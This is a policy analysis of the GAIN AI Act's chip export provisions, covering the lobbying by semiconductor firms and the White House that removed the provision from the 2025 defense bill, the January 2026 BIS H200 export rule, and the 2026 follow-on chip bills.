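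Buyers may avoid a supplier whose government keeps changing the rules. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argued in May that uncertainty and rapid policy shifts were pushing foreign customers toward Chinese suppliers. White House AI adviser David Sacks, whom Howell quotes, warned that Huawei would take orders while American companies filled out forms. The September text's license requirement gave a buyer in Thailand some reason to worry about this.

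ARI replied that the act put "no restrictions" on exports to partners and allies. That was true of the certification but not of the license requirement, which covered Thailand, a US treaty ally. ARI had described the narrow rule and left out the broad one, roughly the reverse of SIA's mistake. Its reply became accurate only with the November rewrite.

Brookings's main argument applies even to sales to China alone. A Chinese company negotiating with Nvidia would know that an American buyer could take the chips at the end of the talks, and so would have less reason to plan around Nvidia's products. Brookings also argued that public notices would depress prices and help foreign rivals bargain. That argument fits the House bill better, because by the time the Brookings article appeared in December, the Senate bill no longer required sellers to publish prices or contract terms.

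There are few estimates of the likely losses. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* cites a New York Fed study of earlier export controls, which found that the affected US suppliers lost $130 billion in market value within 20 days. That is a serious loss, but share prices reflect investors' expectations, and GAIN's certification would have allowed exports once American orders were filled. American Action Forum cites estimates that South Korean firms could gain $21 billion in sales from American losses, European firms $15 billion and Taiwanese firms $14 billion. It doesn't say what policy those estimates assume, and it wrongly describes the act as a "domestic quota".

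American Action Forum and Howell both refer to an Nvidia chip called the "HGX G20", evidently a mistake for the H20, so one critique may have drawn on the other or both on a common source.

### Nvidia's China sales and Huawei's output

China accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue and 24% of AMD's in 2024, according to American Action Forum. Revenue by country is a rough guide to where chips go. Allen notes that Singapore was the billing address for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in one fiscal year but the shipping address for only 2%.

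By autumn 2025, Nvidia was selling almost no AI chips in China, so the act had few sales there left to block. For the quarter ending in October, Nvidia reported record revenue of $57.0 billion, including $51.2 billion from data centers. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4* put H20 sales at about $50 million, or roughly 0.1% of the data center total. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that the company expected no change in the next quarter.

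The act can't have caused the missing orders, since it was not law. In Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress attributes them to geopolitics and growing competition in China. Saari writes in *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia's Geopolitical Strategy* that China's internet regulator had also barred companies from buying H20s. Nvidia could evidently grow without China for at least one quarter, but that doesn't answer SIA's worry about losing the market for good.

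How quickly rivals could replace Nvidia depends largely on Huawei. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* reports a CSIS estimate that Huawei obtained more than two million TSMC-made processor dies through a front company, enough for a million 910Cs. Because TSMC made these dies, they don't show what Chinese factories can make.

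IFP estimates much lower domestic production. It calculates that a million exported H200s would give China about four times as much computing power as the AI chips it could make itself in 2026, which implies domestic output equivalent to roughly 250,000 H200s. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* likewise concluded that Huawei could not fill the gap left by Nvidia in the short term. A Thai buyer unhappy with American paperwork would therefore have had trouble getting Huawei chips in large numbers. These figures can't refute Howell's warning that Chinese companies would soon compete worldwide, because it is a forecast about later years.

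Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that China would pursue self-reliance whatever Washington did. Allen pointed to solar cells and electric cars, where Chinese industry caught up without being provoked by American export controls. But the same testimony contains some of the best evidence for the critics. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, which occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. YMTC did this because it feared future US export controls, although no significant ones applied to it at the time.

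## Who lobbied, how the provision was dropped and what followed

The GAIN AI Act appeared in a Senate draft of the defense bill on September 2, 2025. The Senate passed the bill with the provision in it on October 9, but congressional negotiators had dropped the provision by early December. SIA was among the first to object, though the White House probably had more influence on the outcome.

### From the first draft to the Senate vote

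The Semiconductor Industry Association sent its letter on September 5, a day after Wicker proposed his substitute. Punchbowl News' *Chip industry fights 'America First' export control proposal* reported that the industry was "intensifying" its lobbying while the bill was on the Senate floor, so the letter was probably not its first contact with Congress.

On September 8 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025), a trade group with 80 member companies, wrote to the same four congressional leaders and copied the leaders of the same seven committees. ITI devoted one paragraph to GAIN and also criticized the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking of American chips, and a bill to control remote access to technology through cloud services.

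Unlike SIA, ITI argued that GAIN would strain BIS's limited resources and that Congress should first make sure BIS could enforce the rules it already had. ITI supported a proposed $122 million increase in the BIS budget. The objection about resources was fair for the September text, which would have required licenses for about 105 more destinations. The objection became much weaker in November, when the sponsors removed the worldwide license requirement, though BIS would still have had to check certifications. ITI said its letter gave the collective opinion of its members, not the position of any one company, so the letter is poor evidence of what a particular member wanted.

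Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), or ARI, replied the next day in a joint letter with American Compass. ARI argued that the act only set the order in which buyers were supplied, and that exports could proceed if they didn't create backlogs for Americans.

The House passed its own defense bill in early September, and the news site Nextgov/FCW reports that the bill did not include GAIN. Moolenaar's amendment had therefore failed, so only the Senate's negotiators had a provision to defend.

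By late September the White House had joined the opposition. Akin reported on September 26 that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was urging Senate Republicans to drop the act. The administration feared that the act would undermine its strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China. The first concern is consistent with the broad license requirement in the September text, and the second with the certification.

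There is no evidence that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, sometimes an ally on such issues, joined the fight against the GAIN AI Act. On September 29 the Chamber sent the Armed Services Committees a long list of provisions it supported or opposed, and the act was not on it (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). The Chamber did address export controls, asking for protection from Russian court judgments against companies that comply with them.

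The Senate passed the defense bill on October 9 by 77 votes to 20. That is weak evidence of support for GAIN, since senators were voting on the whole bill. Washington Technology describes the package that carried GAIN as a set of noncontroversial amendments, although Sacks had spent at least two weeks trying to remove GAIN. Still, no senator objected when the Senate adopted the substitute by unanimous consent, though any one of them could have.

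The two main sponsors promoted the act differently. Banks called it "simply an American first amendment" on Steve Bannon's podcast, while Warren talked about small businesses and startups waiting in line behind Chinese technology giants.

### Why Nvidia and its biggest customers disagreed

Nvidia benefits when more buyers compete for its chips, but its largest customers then wait longer and may pay more. The GAIN AI Act would have put those customers ahead of their Chinese competitors in the queue. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by Transport Topics, describes this as the bill's benefit to Microsoft and Amazon.

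Microsoft supported the act in public, but the evidence that Amazon supported it is thinner. Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025) carries a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report that officials in Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they supported the act. The same report lists Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a backer. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's report. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Anthropic's federal lobbying covered GAIN, which shows at least an interest in the bill.

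Meta and Google took no position, according to the Journal, although both are large buyers of AI chips. The exemption for "trusted" companies in the November text may partly explain why some large buyers supported the bill and these two did not, because it was most useful to companies that rent out computing power in many countries. Axios' *Scoop* reports that Amazon and Microsoft responded well to the changes to the bill. Meta mostly used its processors for its own products. Google has a large cloud business, but it designs many of its own AI processors and depends less on Nvidia.

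Other supporters cared more about China's military and AI industry than about delivery times. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* describes a letter that ARI helped organize in the week President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping. The signers included Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass; Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term; and David Feith and Chris McGuire, both formerly of the National Security Council. Several of the signers had worked on China policy inside the White House, which was now trying to kill the measure.

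### How the provision came out

In November the White House Office of Legislative Affairs, which handles the president's business with Congress, joined what had been Sacks's personal campaign against the act. Four sources told Axios that administration officials had called important lawmakers, including the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, and told them to oppose it. Axios put the act's chances at "slim to none".

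Days earlier, the Journal had reported that Trump had taken no position. Both reports can be right, since a president's staff can lobby on a bill without the president speaking about it.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang came to Washington on December 3 and told reporters outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office that he was there to "answer questions about AI". The visit probably came too late to matter much, though Bloomberg treated it as the climax of the lobbying. *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), the original version of the story, appeared at 12:50 p.m. Washington time that day and already reported that lawmakers had kept the act out. The calls to Scalise and others had come weeks before.

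White House opposition explains GAIN's removal better than the provision's absence from the House bill does, though no negotiator has publicly explained the decision. The FIGHT China Act, which would restrict American investment in Chinese military technology, was also in the Senate bill but not the House bill, yet one of Nextgov/FCW's sources was "pretty optimistic and confident" that negotiators would keep it. Absence from the House bill made GAIN easier to remove, but it doesn't explain why negotiators were expecting to treat the two provisions differently.

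### SIA's share of the credit

SIA got what it had asked for, but that doesn't show its lobbying was the cause. The Senate still passed the provision a month after SIA's letter. Bloomberg's account of the outcome credits Nvidia and the White House. Neither that account nor Axios's account of the November calls mentions SIA.

SIA kept working on the issue. Isaacs's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which SIA filed for the last quarter of 2025, lists the GAIN amendment and both November bills. It names two lobbyists, David Isaacs and Molly O'Leary, and ten parts of the government they contacted, including both chambers of Congress, the Commerce Department and the White House. But the form gives a single list of contacts for many subjects, from cybersecurity to defense procurement, so it doesn't show whether SIA discussed GAIN with the White House.

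SIA's lobbying budget was modest. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) reported $500,000 in expenses for the first quarter of 2025, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2026) reported $450,000 for the first quarter of 2026. Those totals cover everything it lobbied on, including taxes, visas and chemicals. The companies on each side spent more:

| Company | Federal lobbying, third quarter of 2025 | Position on GAIN |
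| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | Reportedly for |
| Microsoft | $2.0 million | For |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | Against |
| AMD | $1.5 million | SIA member |
| Anthropic | $1.0 million | Reportedly for |

Nvidia had tripled its lobbying spending in the third quarter, from $620,000 in the second. It is unclear how much of the increase was a response to GAIN, because the quarter began in July, two months before the Senate draft, and Nvidia had other export questions to lobby on. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Banks as telling Huang a year later that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. Banks's figure may cover a longer period, since it is well above the third-quarter total, which includes every subject Nvidia lobbied on.

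The three companies that supported the provision spent $7.4 million that quarter, more than twice as much as Nvidia and AMD together, so money doesn't explain the result. Nvidia's advantage was that the administration already wanted to sell more American chips abroad. Axios reports that Huang had convinced key officials that serving the Chinese market was good for an American company.

SIA's contribution was probably more technical. Lawmakers could easily dismiss Nvidia's objections as one company protecting its sales, but SIA wrote on behalf of the whole industry, and its letter listed drafting problems, several of them real. The sponsors fixed many of those problems in November, but the White House still fought the revised bill. If SIA's letter had been decisive, the fixes should have helped the act more than they did.

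### H200 exports and the January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, five days after Huang's visit, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Bloomberg had reported that the White House was weighing such sales while the defense bill was under negotiation. If GAIN had become law, each of those sales would have needed a certification.

BIS then created its own certification requirement. Its rule in the Federal Register (2026) took effect on January 15 and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips going to China or Macau. To get that review, an exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer, and that making the chips will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for Americans.

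These are close to the promises SIA had called "virtually impossible" to make, and one is broader than GAIN's. The act covered backlogs for the same or a comparable chip, whereas the BIS rule covers orders for *any* of the exporter's chips made with advanced processes. An American customer's order for a Blackwell therefore counts, whether or not a Blackwell is comparable to an H200. The rule does allow for "normal lead times", which addresses SIA's complaint that ordinary production time might count as a backlog.

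| | GAIN AI Act, November text | BIS rule, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on sales to China | Adds a condition to existing licensing | Opens sales that BIS had presumptively refused |
| Offer to US buyers | Right of first refusal | None |
| US orders that count | Backlog for the same or comparable chips | Delay to any order for the exporter's advanced chips |
| Limit on volume | None | Half the US volume of the same chip |
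| Missing certification | Mandatory denial | Presumption of denial |
| Power to change it | Congress | BIS, without public comment |

The most important difference for enforcement is that the rule does not require exporters to offer the chips to American buyers. Under GAIN, a startup that wanted the chips could have claimed them, and its unfilled order would have been evidence against the exporter. The rule instead relies on certifications from the exporter, which BIS promises to confirm "routinely", and gives American customers with unfilled orders no role in the process.

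The cap is cumulative. BIS compares the total computing power of a given chip shipped to China and Macau with the total shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale in the United States. Both totals cover the same chip, so this amounts to counting units. If Nvidia had sold a hypothetical 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could export 200,000 to China and Macau.

Such a limit hardly rises once Americans stop buying a chip. The Institute for Progress estimated combined H100 and H200 sales of only 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, new American purchases would add at most about 11,500 H200s to the limit each quarter. The limit for the H20 would be even tighter, because Nvidia presumably sold few of them in the United States.

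Nvidia might find the capacity promise harder to meet than the cap. It could plausibly make the certification for H200s already in a warehouse, but newly made ones would have raised the question the two sides disputed over GAIN, which was whether exports displace supply for U.S. customers.

BIS also limited the new policy to exports from the United States. A shipment to China directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, still faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia would have to bring the chips to the United States first, where an independent laboratory tests a sample from each shipment. The exporter must also describe the buyer's security and list intended remote users in China and several other countries. BIS expected the changes to produce about 100 more license applications a year.

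The administration lobbied against a supply certification in November, then imposed one in January. These positions are partly consistent, because GAIN would have limited BIS's discretion in order to restrict exports, while the January rule set conditions on exports the president had decided to allow, and BIS can loosen those conditions at any time. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of a defense bill, gives BIS that flexibility by letting it issue such rules without asking for public comment.

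H200 sales seem to have disappointed Nvidia. By March 2026 the company had stopped making H200s for China, according to the Financial Times report mentioned earlier. In December Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s altogether and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips had earned it $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter.

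### The bills of 2026

GAIN's defeat did not end the campaign for tighter controls, and SIA prepared for more of it. Its filing for the first quarter of 2026 lists a third lobbyist, James Redstone, formerly on the staff of the House Appropriations Committee. SIA still lobbied on GAIN that quarter, along with a series of other chip bills. Three of those have gone furthest:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act, another Banks bill, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
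- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

GAIN would have let Nvidia sell to China after serving American customers. Banks's new bill, AI OVERWATCH, would bar Nvidia from selling its best chips there even if no American customer wanted them. That rule would be harsher for chipmakers but much simpler to follow.

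SIA came out against the Chip Security Act in March. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), Neuffer said that members opposed chip smuggling but could not support "blanket mandates" for untested and possibly infeasible on-chip mechanisms. He warned that these mechanisms could undermine foreign trust in American chips, similar to his earlier warning about GAIN.

In July, Banks got AI OVERWATCH into the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). China objected to the plan to put all three measures in the bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

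The politics had also turned against Nvidia. On December 3, 2026, exactly a year after his visit to the Speaker's office, Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee about chip smuggling. He conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*) but maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Warren, both attacking him. Banks brought up the GAIN fight and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment.

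Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time that same day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). SIA had complained in 2025 that GAIN bypassed the committees, but this time Scott, who chairs the committee responsible for export controls, had agreed to the additions. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.
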